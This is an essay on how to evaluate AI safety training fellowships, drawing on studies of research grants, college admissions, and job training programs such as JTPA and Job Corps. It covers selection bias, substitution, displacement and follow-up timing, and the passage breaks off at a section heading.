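Research funders often rank proposals and pay for them from the top down until the money runs out, which suits this design well. The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research gives early-career grants of €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Inequality in science funding* (2018), it received just over 4,000 proposals between 2002 and 2008. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared applicants one or two places above the funding line with those one or two places below it:

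| | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Won one, among those who applied | 25% | 44% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in grants than the narrow losers, excluding the first grant. Applicants with neighboring ranks elsewhere on the list showed no such gap, so it is unlikely to reflect small differences in talent.

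Part of the 16-point gap arose because the narrow losers were less likely to apply again. Bol and colleagues call this part substantial without giving a share, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, another 19% of them would have applied. At the losers' own success rate of 25%, about 5% more of them would have won a mid-career grant, which is about 30% of the gap. At the winners' success rate of 44%, about 8% more would have won, or half the gap. The true share could be below 30% if the people who gave up had weaker proposals than those who tried again.

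Most of the narrow losers had not left academia or moved abroad. They may have stopped applying because they expected to lose again. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of winning plus any harm from losing, as would a study of rejected fellowship applicants. An admission lottery has this problem too, but narrow losers may be more likely than lottery losers to conclude that they are not good enough.

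Even a small harm from rejection would matter for a program that rejects most of its applicants. If each of MATS's roughly 2,000 rejections in summer 2026 lowered someone's chance of entering the field by just 1 percentage point, the field would lose about 20 people. To make up for that, the fellowship would have to raise the chance by 16 points for each of the 126 people who got an offer. Nobody has measured whether rejection does this harm in AI safety. Bol and colleagues suggest telling near-winners how close they came, which would cost a program almost nothing.

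The effects of US fellowships look smaller than those in the Dutch study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gives fellowships to people who have recently finished a doctorate. In *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) found that these fellowships raised the chance of winning a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. In the Dutch study, the chance of winning a mid-career grant rose by 16 points. The awards differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The Dutch scheme is also the main source of money for young scientists in the country, so rejected applicants have fewer alternatives.

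Studies disagree about whether funding makes people publish more. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers everyone who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. Winning one led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. Their earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, found that standard research grants also produced about one extra publication, but this was an increase of only 7% for these more productive researchers. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

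In both analyses, ordinary regression gave about the same answer as regression discontinuity. That is encouraging for programs without a clear cutoff, though LaLonde's results are a reason not to count on the two methods agreeing.

### The trouble with following only those who stay

Another study of NIH applicants seems to show that failure is good for people. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a research grant, worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one. Among those who later applied for or received other NIH grants, the near misses did better work by one common measure. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

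But a near miss also made people 12.6 percentage points more likely to disappear from the NIH system permanently. If the weaker researchers left, the average performance of those who remained would rise even if rejection improved nobody.

Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing enough low-performing winners to equalize the dropout rates, and the near misses still outperformed the remaining winners. This check assumes that everyone who stays after losing would also have stayed after winning. That may not be true, because Wang and colleagues count people as having stayed only if they later seek or receive more NIH money, and some may do so only because they lost. The result may be real, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone on each side of the cutoff.

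A fellowship would have the same problem if it compared its alumni only with rejected applicants who still work in AI safety. Those applicants might look just as accomplished as the fellows, or more so, even if rejection had driven many others out of the field. An evaluator has to follow up everyone who applied, including people who have left.

### Two cutoffs at Start-Up Chile

In a 2018 paper, Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee used two cutoffs to find out which parts of Start-Up Chile mattered. The program, a government-backed accelerator for young companies, gave every company it admitted a cash grant and shared office space. After a second competition, it also gave a minority of them entrepreneurship schooling, which included regular meetings about their goals and progress.

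Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared companies that narrowly missed admission with those that narrowly got in, and found no evidence that money and office space alone improved companies' performance. They also compared companies that narrowly missed the schooling with those that narrowly qualified for it, and found that companies that got schooling as well as money and office space performed significantly better.

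The two results come from different groups of companies, because only those already admitted could compete for the schooling. Stronger companies might also have made better use of the money alone. Still, an evaluation of the whole accelerator would have averaged the two groups and could easily have found little effect. A fellowship that gives every fellow a stipend and a desk, then selects some for extra mentoring or a longer stay, could likewise use the second selection to evaluate the extra support separately.

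### Where else did people apply?

Studies of elite colleges face the same selection bias as evaluations of fellowships. In 2002, Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger found a simple way to account for some of it, using data on students who entered selective US colleges in 1976. After adjusting for students' own test scores and family background, they found that those whose college had an average SAT score 100 points higher later earned about 7% or 8% more.

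Dale and Krueger then compared students who had applied to similar sets of colleges and received similar decisions but attended different colleges. The earnings advantage fell to about zero. It also disappeared when they adjusted for the average SAT score of the colleges each student had applied to, without using the colleges' decisions. Where people apply reflects their ambition and their confidence in their ability, which test scores and family income don't capture. But students from poorer families did seem to earn more if they attended a more selective college.

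The method does not show why two students with the same offers chose differently. A student who turns down a more famous college may have a scholarship elsewhere, or a career plan that does not depend on the college's name. If such students were unusually likely to do well, the comparison would understate how much the famous college helps everyone else.

This is another reason for fellowships to ask applicants what else they have applied for. A fellow who also applied to three AI safety organizations is probably more like a rejected applicant who did the same than like one who applied for the fellowship on a whim. Evaluators could also check some of these answers later, which they can't do with applicants' ratings of their own motivation.

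### People taken from a waitlist

Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman published a different comparison in 2023, covering the eight Ivy League colleges, Stanford, MIT, Duke and the University of Chicago. These colleges put some applicants on a waitlist and later admit a few of them. Everyone on the list came close to getting in, and who is admitted can depend on what the incoming class happens to lack, such as a player of a particular instrument.

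People admitted from the waitlist might still be better than the rest in ways that the data miss. Chetty and colleagues tested this by checking other elite colleges' decisions on the same applicants. Those colleges had read similar essays and references, which researchers could not fully code. If one college had picked the stronger people from its waitlist, the others should have admitted them more often too, but they did not. This is a kind of placebo test for hidden quality, and it is more thorough than comparing test scores.

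Attending one of the twelve colleges instead of a highly selective public university raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half, nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school, and tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was much smaller, which fits what Dale and Krueger found. Many of the students were still young, so the earnings results rely partly on predictions from their early jobs.

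A large effect at the top can barely change the average, especially if researchers measure earnings by rank. Suppose a college moves 5 of every 100 students from the 95th percentile of earnings to the 99th and doesn't affect the rest. The average rank rises by 5 × 4 / 100 = 0.2 of a percentile, which few studies could detect. Similarly, a fellowship could have little effect on how many people enter AI safety but still increase how many later lead research teams.

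Fellowships could use the waitlist design if they keep a reserve list and fill places when people drop out. It works best when the choice of whom to admit depends on something like which mentor has a free place. If staff call people in order of merit, those who get in are the better candidates, and the evaluator again has to compare people on either side of a cutoff. Where two fellowships receive many of the same applications, each one's decisions could be used to check the other's reserve list. Each round would probably admit very few people this way, so an evaluator would have to combine several years of lists, and programs would need to record the order of late offers and the reason for each.

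## What if rejected applicants train elsewhere, or graduates take jobs others would have had?

If rejected applicants train elsewhere, a randomized trial measures what a program adds to the other training on offer, which can be much less than the benefit of training over no training. If graduates take jobs that others would have had, a trial can show a large effect on the graduates even though the field gains nobody. Economists call the first problem substitution and the second displacement. Random assignment prevents neither, because both happen after applicants are assigned.

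### When the control group trains too

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) paid for classroom courses, subsidized jobs and job-search help for several hundred thousand poor Americans a year. Between 1987 and 1989, researchers randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 of its more than 600 training centers either to be offered a place or to a control group. Young men who were offered a place earned $854 less over the next 18 months than those in the control group, and young women earned about the same either way. Congress then cut the budget for training young people from $540 million in 1994 to $110 million in 1995.

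Heckman and Smith (2000), in *The Sensitivity of Experimental Impact Estimates*, doubt that the trial could support such a firm conclusion. The researchers had to approach more than 200 centers to find 16 that would take part. When Heckman and Smith drew random sets of 15 centers from the trial's data, the young men's loss was not statistically significant in almost half of the sets.

They were also concerned about what people did after the draw. About 40% of those offered a place never enrolled. The standard correction for such dropouts, which Howard Bloom proposed in 1984, divides the estimated effect of the offer by the share who enrolled, as evaluators do for admission lotteries. About 63% of the young men enrolled, so the estimated effect on those who did is −$854 / 0.63 ≈ −$1,356. This assumes that dropouts did as well as they would have in the control group. About half of them got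 some help from the program, mostly counseling or job-search advice, but Heckman and Smith report that adjusting for this in reasonable ways changes the estimate only modestly.

Substitution is harder to correct for. JTPA was usually not the only subsidized training available locally, and many of the colleges and firms that taught its trainees were open to anyone. Among young men whom staff had recommended for classroom training, 55% of those offered a place received some within 18 months, but so did about 35% of the control group. For young women, the shares were 59% and 40%. If a course raised the earnings of each man who took it by $1,000, average earnings in the two groups of men would differ by only about $200.

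A small gap of this kind can mean that the program is no better than its competitors, even if all of them work. Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000) warn in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments* against reading it as evidence that the training itself is useless. The same problem arose in a South Indian trial of a program that gave very poor households what they needed to start a new livelihood. According to NYU DRI's *Our Research*, households earned money from the new livelihood but gave up wage labor to do it, so the trial found no lasting net gain. A very similar program made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where the alternative wage work was less attractive.

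### Correcting for substitution

To estimate the effect of training compared with no training, evaluators can divide the difference in average outcomes between admission lottery winners and losers by the difference in the share who trained anywhere, instead of the share who attended one program.

Suppose a fellowship picks 100 of 200 good applicants by lottery, and all 100 attend. Of the 100 losers, 40 join another fellowship that is just as good. Attending a fellowship raises a person's chance of entering the field from 40% to 70%. Then 70 winners enter the field, compared with 40 × 0.7 + 60 × 0.4 = 52 losers. The gap is 18 percentage points. Dividing it by 0.6, the difference between the winners' and losers' attendance rates (1 − 0.4), gives 30 points, the true effect of a fellowship.

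The answer is right because training has the same effect on everyone and the other fellowship is equally good. If the other fellowship raised people's chances by only 15 points, 46 losers would enter the field. The gap would be 24 points, and the correction would give 24 / 0.6 = 40 points, which is too high.

The correction can also go wrong when the people who gain most from training find it elsewhere. Say training adds 50 points for the 40 who would find another fellowship and 10 points for the other 60, an average of 26. Then 66 winners and 60 losers enter the field, and the correction gives 6 / 0.6 = 10 points, which is the effect on people who train only if they win. Heckman and Smith call the assumption that rules this out "very strong". It requires either that training has the same effect on everyone or that people don't act on what they know about their own likely gain.

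In the JTPA trial the choice of correction mattered a great deal. These are estimates of what classroom training did to earnings over the following year, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Method | Young men | Young women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, uncorrected | $334 (511) | −$53 (291) |
| Corrected for the share who trained | $1,883 (2,877) | −$254 (1,403) |
| Corrected for hours of training | $693 (1,059) | −$81 (544) |
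| Regression, trained people against dropouts | $1,654 (542) | $1,646 (309) |
| Difference-in-differences, trained people against dropouts | $2,114 (594) | $1,542 (365) |

None of the corrected figures is distinguishable from zero. The methods in the last two rows drop the control group and compare people in the treatment group who trained with those who didn't. Their estimates look much more precise, but this comparison brings back selection bias. For women, these methods suggest a gain of more than $1,500 where the trial found none, and we can't tell from the data how much of it is real.

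Counting hours instead of people could matter even more for AI safety programs, which vary widely in length. Suppose every winner completes a 480-hour fellowship and half of the losers take a 30-hour online course. If the evaluator counts both as training, 100% of winners and 50% of losers were trained, and the correction doubles the estimate. If the evaluator uses hours instead, winners average 480 and losers average 15, so the correction raises the estimate by only about 3%.

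### Where rejected fellowship applicants can go

A rejected applicant to an AI safety fellowship has many alternatives. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Kairos, which runs the mentorship program SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 mentees in one round.

Nobody has published how many rejected applicants take up these alternatives. The nearest evidence is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships. Of these, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. Among alumni of ERA, a research fellowship, 20.2% went on to another fellowship, compared with 6.9% of MATS alumni.

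These figures cover only accepted applicants who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn. Rejected applicants have more reason to look for another program but are less likely to be accepted, so their rate could be higher or lower than 11%. Still, people in these data move between programs often enough to complicate any count of successes. If someone does ERA, then MATS, then gets a job, both programs can count that person as a successful alumnus. If ERA helped someone get into MATS, a trial of ERA would include the benefit of MATS in ERA's effect.

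Programs could easily increase substitution by helping rejected applicants find other training. Żurek reports that some strong candidates already get a recommendation for another program, and suggests further steps, such as listing open programs in rejection emails or sending applicants who were nearly accepted straight to another program's interview. If a fellowship did this during a trial, its measured effect would fall even though the applicants and the field were better off. Withholding this help to get a cleaner result would not be worthwhile. An evaluator can instead ask everyone in both groups which programs they joined, when, and for how many hours.

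Substitution can also make a fellowship look less cost-effective than it is, because it shrinks the measured effect. In the example above, the fellowship provides 100 places and 18 more winners than losers end up in the field, which suggests 5.6 places per extra career. But without the fellowship, 40 of its fellows would have trained elsewhere. If other fellowships add a place for anyone who meets their standard, they would have paid to train those 40. The fellowship then adds a net 60 places, or 3.3 for each extra career. If the other fellowships are full, the 40 would have displaced 40 other people. Assuming those people gain as much from training as the fellows do, they add another 12 careers, making 30 careers from 100 places, which is also 3.3 places per career. Both cases probably occur in AI safety, since many fellowships are extremely selective but, according to Żurek, many also accept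 fewer people than they have room for.

### Job counseling in France

Displacement is harder to detect than substitution because the people who lose out may not be in the study. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial designed to find them. The French government was paying private agencies up to €2,100 per person to help young, college-educated job seekers into stable work. Each agency caseworker handled about 30 people, compared with 120 at the public employment service.

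The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered the counseling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then chose at random which people in each market would get the offer. Unlike in an ordinary trial, some of the people left out lived among people who were getting help, while others lived where nobody was. If counseling only moves jobs from one person to another, the first group should do worse than the second.

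People offered counseling did take jobs that others would have had. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, after eight months they were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same area who had no offer. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas with no counseling. Compared with job seekers in those areas, an offer raised employment by only 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so most of the apparent benefit came from harm to the comparison group. In the most competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 points worse off. By twelve months, the gains for people offered counseling had disappeared.

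Counseling did help the people who used it. Only 35% of those offered counseling enrolled, and the rest faced the same extra competition as people without an offer. If the rest also lost 2.1 points, those who enrolled must have gained about 5 points for the average across everyone offered counseling to be 0.4.

The evidence for displacement is less uniform than these averages suggest. In preliminary slides from 2012, Crépon and colleagues found it among unemployed men, whose chances of finding work fell by 3.9 points (standard error 1.6) if they lived in a program area but weren't offered the program. They were surprised to find no such effect among women. *Does job search assistance reduce unemployment?* reports that in a later Swedish experiment, job-search help reduced unemployment among the people who got it and raised it among those who didn't. In the Swedish researchers' labor-market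 model, extending the help to everyone would still lower overall unemployment, so displacement may cancel only part of a program's benefit.

Job-search help may displace more people than training does, because it mainly changes who finds a vacancy first, whereas training can make someone worth hiring for a job that would otherwise stay empty. But Crépon and colleagues found more displacement where educated job seekers competed mainly with one another, as applicants for junior AI safety jobs do.

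### How a field can gain nobody

Suppose 400 equally good people are looking for AI safety jobs. A fellowship draws 100 of them at random from 200 applicants, and the other 200 people never apply. Without the fellowship, half of each group would get a job:

| | Fellows | Control group | Never applied | Total in the field | Trial's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fellowship | 50 | 50 | 100 | 200 | – |
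| Fellows displace the control group | 70 | 30 | 100 | 200 | 40 points |
| Fellows displace people outside the trial | 70 | 50 | 80 | 200 | 20 points |
| Employers create jobs for the fellows | 70 | 50 | 100 | 220 | 20 points |

If fellows displace the control group, the trial's estimate is twice the fellows' actual gain, because it adds the control group's losses to that gain. If they displace people outside the trial, the estimate of 20 points is right for the fellows, but the field is no larger. The trial's data would look the same if employers had created 20 new jobs, and neither a larger sample nor perfect follow-up would reveal the difference.

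A placement can add value even if the fellow takes a job someone else would have had. If fellows do 20 such jobs 10% better than the people they displaced would have, the field gains the equivalent of two workers. The gain may also depend on where the displaced people end up, since some will find another safety job and others will leave the field for good.

The French design would be very hard to copy in AI safety because it needs many separate job markets, and AI safety has something closer to a single international one. Evaluators therefore have to ask whether the field's employers have jobs they can't fill.

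### Is AI safety short of people or of jobs?

The number of AI safety jobs is unlikely to be fixed over the long run, because the field has grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, and it argues that recruiting and training more of them is still badly neglected. Clay also estimates that about 80% of fellowship alumni now work in AI safety, though that was a quick judgment based on LinkedIn profiles. Even if the estimate is roughly right, the table shows that every one of those jobs might otherwise have gone to someone else.

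Critics have long suspected that training programs produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, accepted that this was a real concern, and replied in part that some alumni's projects were attracting their own funding. Alumni who found organizations are an important exception to displacement because they create jobs for other people. According to Żurek, MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organizations. But these organizations may be competing for grants that would have paid for jobs elsewhere, so displacement could still occur through funding.

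For junior researchers, the recent evidence mostly points to a shortage of jobs and supervisors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described many talented juniors entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them, so even organizations with money to hire waited for people who could work independently. Many expected demand for junior technical work to fall further as AI takes over more of it. These are impressions from people MATS chose to interview, but they are unwelcome findings for an organization that trains junior researchers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a tally of job postings taken from employers' own hiring systems, is consistent with them. Only 11 of its 69 roles state a minimum level of experience, and the median among those is four years.

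Other roles seem to be short of qualified candidates. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programs, wrote in April 2026 that research postings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while postings for program managers, operations staff and other generalists often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements. They also think that additional researchers now add less than they used to, especially outside the top 10%. Their numbers come from experience and anecdotes, and they were announcing a new program for generalists, which gave them a reason to stress that shortage.

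Much of the disagreement therefore comes from treating AI safety as one job market. If these accounts are right, a graduate who becomes a junior researcher has probably taken a job that someone nearly as good would have had, while one who becomes a head of operations may have filled a job that would have stayed empty. A placement rate that combines the two doesn't show this difference. Żurek reaches a similar view, but thinks new research programs would still be useful if they drew on more senior people or trained for the roles that remain hard to fill. Żurek's review relies heavily on a few organizations that publish a lot, including MATS, so its agreement with the other sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

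### What hiring records could settle

Employers have information about displacement that programs can't get from their alumni. Their records would show how long each post stayed open, how often they had to advertise it again, and how many applicants they considered good enough to hire. Posts that stay open for months with no acceptable applicant suggest a shortage of people, whereas five acceptable runners-up for a post filled within weeks would suggest a shortage of jobs.

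The most direct evidence of displacement would come from cases where an employer's first choice turns down the job. Suppose 40 fellowship graduates turned down job offers, and the employers soon filled 30 of those posts with other candidates. That would suggest that about three-quarters of such hires displace someone and a quarter add a person to the field. The estimate would be rough, because people turn down less attractive jobs more often. It would also help to know how the replacements compared with the first choices, and where the runners-up went when the first choice accepted.

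Some employers don't have a fixed number of posts and will hire anyone who meets their standard. Hiring one more good candidate there displaces nobody, at least until the employer runs out of money or supervisors. MATS Research also found some larger organizations that had room for more people but could not get approval to hire them. Training more candidates, even very good ones, would not help those employers.

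Hiring managers can answer most of this in a minute if someone asks them at the time of the hire who was next on the list and what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied. A year later they may not remember, and knowing how the hire turned out could bias their answers.

### Saving employers time, and getting people in sooner

Program staff can reasonably reply that even if a fellow takes a job someone else would have had, the employer may have chosen better or with less effort. MATS Research reports that employers trust experience of working with someone, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship provides both. Some organizations suggested four-week work trials that would produce little research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates.

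This benefit goes to employers, so comparing the careers of fellows and rejected applicants would miss it. Evaluators could measure it by asking hiring managers how many hours they would have spent finding someone as good. If a cohort leads to 50 hires and saves 40 hours of senior staff time on each, that is 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. In a field with too few supervisors, this could be worth a good deal, but the time mentors spend on fellows must be subtracted. If that time exceeds what employers save on hiring, the fellowship needs other benefits to justify it.

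Screening also complicates the trial's result. If employers hire fellows because the fellowship has vetted them, fellows will do better than equally good people in the control group even if they learned nothing. A program could separate the effect of vetting from the effect of training by giving some rejected applicants a short work trial and a written assessment but no teaching, and measuring how much the gap with fellows shrinks.

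Staff also argue that a fellowship gets people into the field sooner, including those who would have arrived anyway. Suppose 50 of the 100 fellows would have found safety jobs without help, and the fellowship brings them in six months earlier. That adds 25 years of work, none of which would show up in a count of who is employed two years later. But the fellowship adds this work only if the jobs would otherwise have been vacant for those six months. Counseling in France also got people into work sooner, and much of that gain came at the expense of other job seekers.

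## Which outcomes should be measured, and how long after the program?

Evaluators should measure outcomes at several dates, because the same program can look harmful after one year, useful after three and ineffective after five. This happened with Job Corps, the federal program for disadvantaged young people. Evaluators also need outcomes that they can observe as easily for rejected applicants as for participants, which takes some care with most measures of an AI safety career.

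### Job Corps year by year

Job Corps takes people aged 16 to 24. Most of them live at a training center, where they learn a trade and study for a GED, a substitute for a high school diploma. They stay about eight months on average. Between late 1994 and early 1996, nearly all eligible applicants in the mainland United States went through a random draw. Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell (2006), in *National Job Corps Study and Longer-Term Follow-Up Study*, compared 9,409 people who could enroll with 5,977 who had to stay out for three years. They estimated the effect of taking part on yearly earnings, in 1995 dollars, from tax records and from a survey that covered the first four years:

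| Year | Tax records | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | −$368 | – |
| 1996 | −$243 | −$812 |
| 1997 | +$238 | +$406 |
| 1998 | +$302 | +$1,350 |
| 1999 | +$59 | – |
| 2000 | −$14 | – |
| 2002 | +$107 | – |
| 2004 | −$25 | – |

Participants earned less than the control group at first because they were training instead of working. They then earned more for two years, but after 1998 the difference was never statistically significant. The effects estimated from surveys are larger than those from tax records, partly because people reported much higher earnings to interviewers than employers reported to the tax authorities. Some of this gap in reported earnings came from cash work.

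An evaluator who stopped measuring earnings in 1998 would have had to guess how long the gain would last. Using later tax records, Schochet and colleagues concluded that the program cost society more than it returned, except for people who had applied at ages 20 to 24. That group kept earning about $750 a year more than its controls through 2004.

Schochet (2018), in *National Job Corps Study*, returned to the tax records 20 years after random assignment. In 2015, 64.1% of the program group and 64.0% of the control group had wage jobs. Among the oldest applicants, the estimated effect of taking part on employment was 4.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4, so it could be chance. The website Straight Talk on Evidence objects that a later journal article's abstract presents these results as a success, and the objection seems fair. For people who had applied at 18 or 19, the estimated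 effect on employment in 2013 and 2014 was −4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is stronger evidence of harm than there is of benefit for the oldest group. Schochet and colleagues had noted in 2006 that the oldest students stayed in the program longer and that staff found them more motivated, which may explain their gains. They could not explain why those who had applied at 18 or 19 never showed any gain in earnings.

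### Effects that take time to appear

In other training programs, the effects have tended to grow at first. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), in *What Works?*, pooled 857 estimates from 207 studies of training, job-search help and subsidized jobs in many countries:

| Time since the program ended | Average effect on employment (points) | Median effect (points) | Share of all estimates significantly positive |
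|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a year | 1.6 | 1.0 | 40% |
| One to two years | 5.4 | 3.0 | 52% |
| More than two years | 8.7 | 4.9 | 61% |

People in training look for work less, so they begin their job search later than the comparison group. Economists call this slow start a lock-in effect. A fellowship could have the same effect, because someone who spends three months on a research project has less time for job applications. This would make the fellowship look worse in a comparison made in the week it ends.

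The table exaggerates how long effects keep growing. When Card and colleagues tracked the same program over time, its effect typically grew between the first year and the second, mainly in training programs. After that, the average change was about zero, so the rise from 5.4 to 8.7 points comes mostly from differences between the programs in the two rows. The randomized trials also give less support for growth, since their estimates tended to start higher and then shrink. Card and colleagues advise caution about this pattern because many of the trials tested job-search help, which pushes people into work quickly. Their longest follow-ups typically ended about three years after the program, which may be too early to detect a gain that later fades, as the Job Corps gain did.

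### Programs that look good early get longer follow-ups

Researchers are more likely to keep following a program if its first results were good, which makes lasting effects look larger than they usually are. MDRC's *Do Meta-Analyses Oversell the Longer-Term Effects of Programs?* measures this bias in MDRC's randomized trials at US colleges. The trials tested 39 programs, from messages encouraging summer enrollment to a package of advising, tutoring and free tuition. The 12 programs with full graduation data had raised second-semester enrollment by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 1.2 points for the rest.

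The 12 programs raised graduation rates by an average of 4.6 points. If the other 27 had proportionally smaller effects on graduation (4.6 × 1.2 / 4.4 ≈ 1.3 points), the average for all 39 would be about 2.3 points, half the average for the 12. The true average could be higher or lower, because nobody knows whether late effects are proportional to early ones.

There are innocent reasons why programs with strong early results get longer follow-up. Funders would rather pay to follow a program that might have lasting effects, and staff whose program started weakly may prefer to redesign it. But if a fellowship follows up with its 2023 cohort because several members have become well known, the results will make the program look better than it was. Evaluators can avoid this by setting the follow-up dates and budget before they see any results.

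### Asking participants whether it helped

Long follow-ups are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to ask participants what difference a program made. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, tested whether the answers can be trusted. One of their tests used the trial of training under the Job Training Partnership Act. About 18 months after the draw, a survey asked participants whether the program had helped them get a job or perform better on the job. Smith and colleagues set the answers beside the experimental effects of being offered a place:

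| Group | Said it helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months (standard error) | Effect on employment in month 18 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 63% | +$538 (379) | +2 |
| Women | 65% | +$751 (236) | +4 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 (463) | −3 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 (295) | 0 |

The two groups of young people gave the program better reviews than the adults did, although it seems to have done less for them.

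Four groups are too few to settle the question, so Smith and colleagues also estimated the program's effect on each participant in two ways. First, they used the trial to estimate how the effect varied with characteristics such as education and work history, and predicted each person's effect from those characteristics. Second, they assumed that the program did not change how people ranked by earnings. Under that assumption, a participant at the 75th percentile of the treatment group would, without the program, have earned as much as someone at the 75th percentile of the control group, so the difference between those two earnings figures is that person's estimated effect. They then checked whether people with larger estimated effects were more likely to say that the program had helped.

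The first method showed almost no relation, while the second showed a clear positive relation for women, none for men, and a negative one for young people. More than half of the participants who had earned nothing in 18 months still said the program had helped them.

Other things predicted the answers better. According to Smith and colleagues, people were more likely to credit the program if they had received one of its more expensive services, were earning well at the time, or were earning more than before they applied. They seem to have judged the program by how much it spent on them and how their lives were going, without working out what would have happened otherwise. Smith and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations: their estimates of individual effects are imprecise, and participants may have had benefits in mind that don't show up in 18 months of earnings.

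The same test on the Supported Work program also found essentially no relation. A third test, on a welfare reform in Connecticut, found a modest positive one. Participants there had to say whether they agreed that the reform's time limit had made them go to work sooner. Smith and colleagues suspect that the more specific wording helped, but the program and the participants were also different.

People can also misremember how skilled they were before a program. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills class or a waiting list. The class did not improve students' grades, but those who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list. The two groups gave their current skills similar ratings, but the students who took the class remembered their old skills as worse than they had said at the time.

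Alumni of a fellowship could make the same mistakes. Someone with a good safety job and fond memories of a mentor may sincerely believe they owe the job to the fellowship. Asking alumni what they would have done otherwise is better than asking whether they found the program helpful. Smith and colleagues propose asking participants for the percent chance that they would be employed today if they had not taken part. For a fellowship, the question would be about working in AI safety. The average answer estimates how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, which is 50 in the invented fellowship where 70 of 100 enter it. But if those fellows underrate their own earlier prospects and answer 35% on average, the estimated effect is 35 percentage points instead of 20.

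A fellowship that held an admission lottery could check how accurately alumni estimate their chance of entering the field without the program. It would compare the winners' average estimate with the share of losers who entered the field. Until someone has done that, an alumni survey is better at showing which parts of a program people valued than at estimating the program's effect.

### When an early result can stand in for a later one

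Evaluators who can't wait five years can use an earlier measure, which statisticians call a surrogate, to predict the later outcome. Suppose the invented fellowship admits people by lottery, and after 18 months 70 of 100 winners and 50 of 100 losers have a job in AI safety. Past experience suggests that 80% of people with such a job at 18 months will be in the field at five years, compared with 20% of people without one. The predicted number in the field at five years is then 70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.2 = 62 for winners and 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 for losers. The fellowship's effect is 20 percentage points at 18 months and a predicted 12 points at five years.

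The prediction is right only if the 80% and the 20% hold for winners and losers alike. Write $M_i$ for the early measure and $Y_i$ for the later outcome, with $Z_i = 1$ for winners as before. The condition is

$$E[Y_i \mid M_i, Z_i = 1] = E[Y_i \mid M_i, Z_i = 0].$$

Winners and losers with the same early result must do equally well later, on average. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it makes the two groups alike at the start, but the winners who have found a job by month 18 may still differ from the losers who have.

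The condition fails if the fellowship draws in people who are less committed than those who would have come anyway. If only 40% of the 20 extra people are still in the field after five years, 54 winners are in the field at that point (50 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.2), and the later effect is 4 points. If only 10% of the extra people stay, the total is 48 and the later effect is −2 points, because some of the extra people would have entered later without the fellowship and stayed longer.

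It also fails if the program works in a way the early measure doesn't capture. A fellow who starts a doctorate in AI safety may have no job 18 months after the program but still do important work in year six.

Job Corps shows that a surrogate outcome can look promising and still mislead. Taking part raised the share of people with a vocational certificate by 31 percentage points and, among those who arrived without a high school credential, the share with a GED by 21 points. It also gave participants about 1,000 extra hours of education and training. People with more education generally earn more, so these results would have supported a forecast of lasting earnings gains, but the gains faded. Schochet and colleagues think this happened because people in both the program and control groups learned job skills through work.

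Early results can also mislead funders who use them to rank programs. The government rated Job Corps centers on what their students achieved during and after the program. Students at top-rated centers did earn more later, but so did control group members whom staff had expected to send to the same centers:

| Center's rating | Program group, total earnings 1998–2004 | Control group |
|---|---|---|
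| High | $61,582 | $61,749 |
| Medium | $51,776 | $51,920 |
| Low | $46,414 | $43,496 |

High ratings went to centers with less disadvantaged students, and if anything the low-rated centers helped their students the most. A funder who ranks fellowships by placement rate could likewise reward the one that admits people who already have the best prospects.

### Four measures for a fellowship

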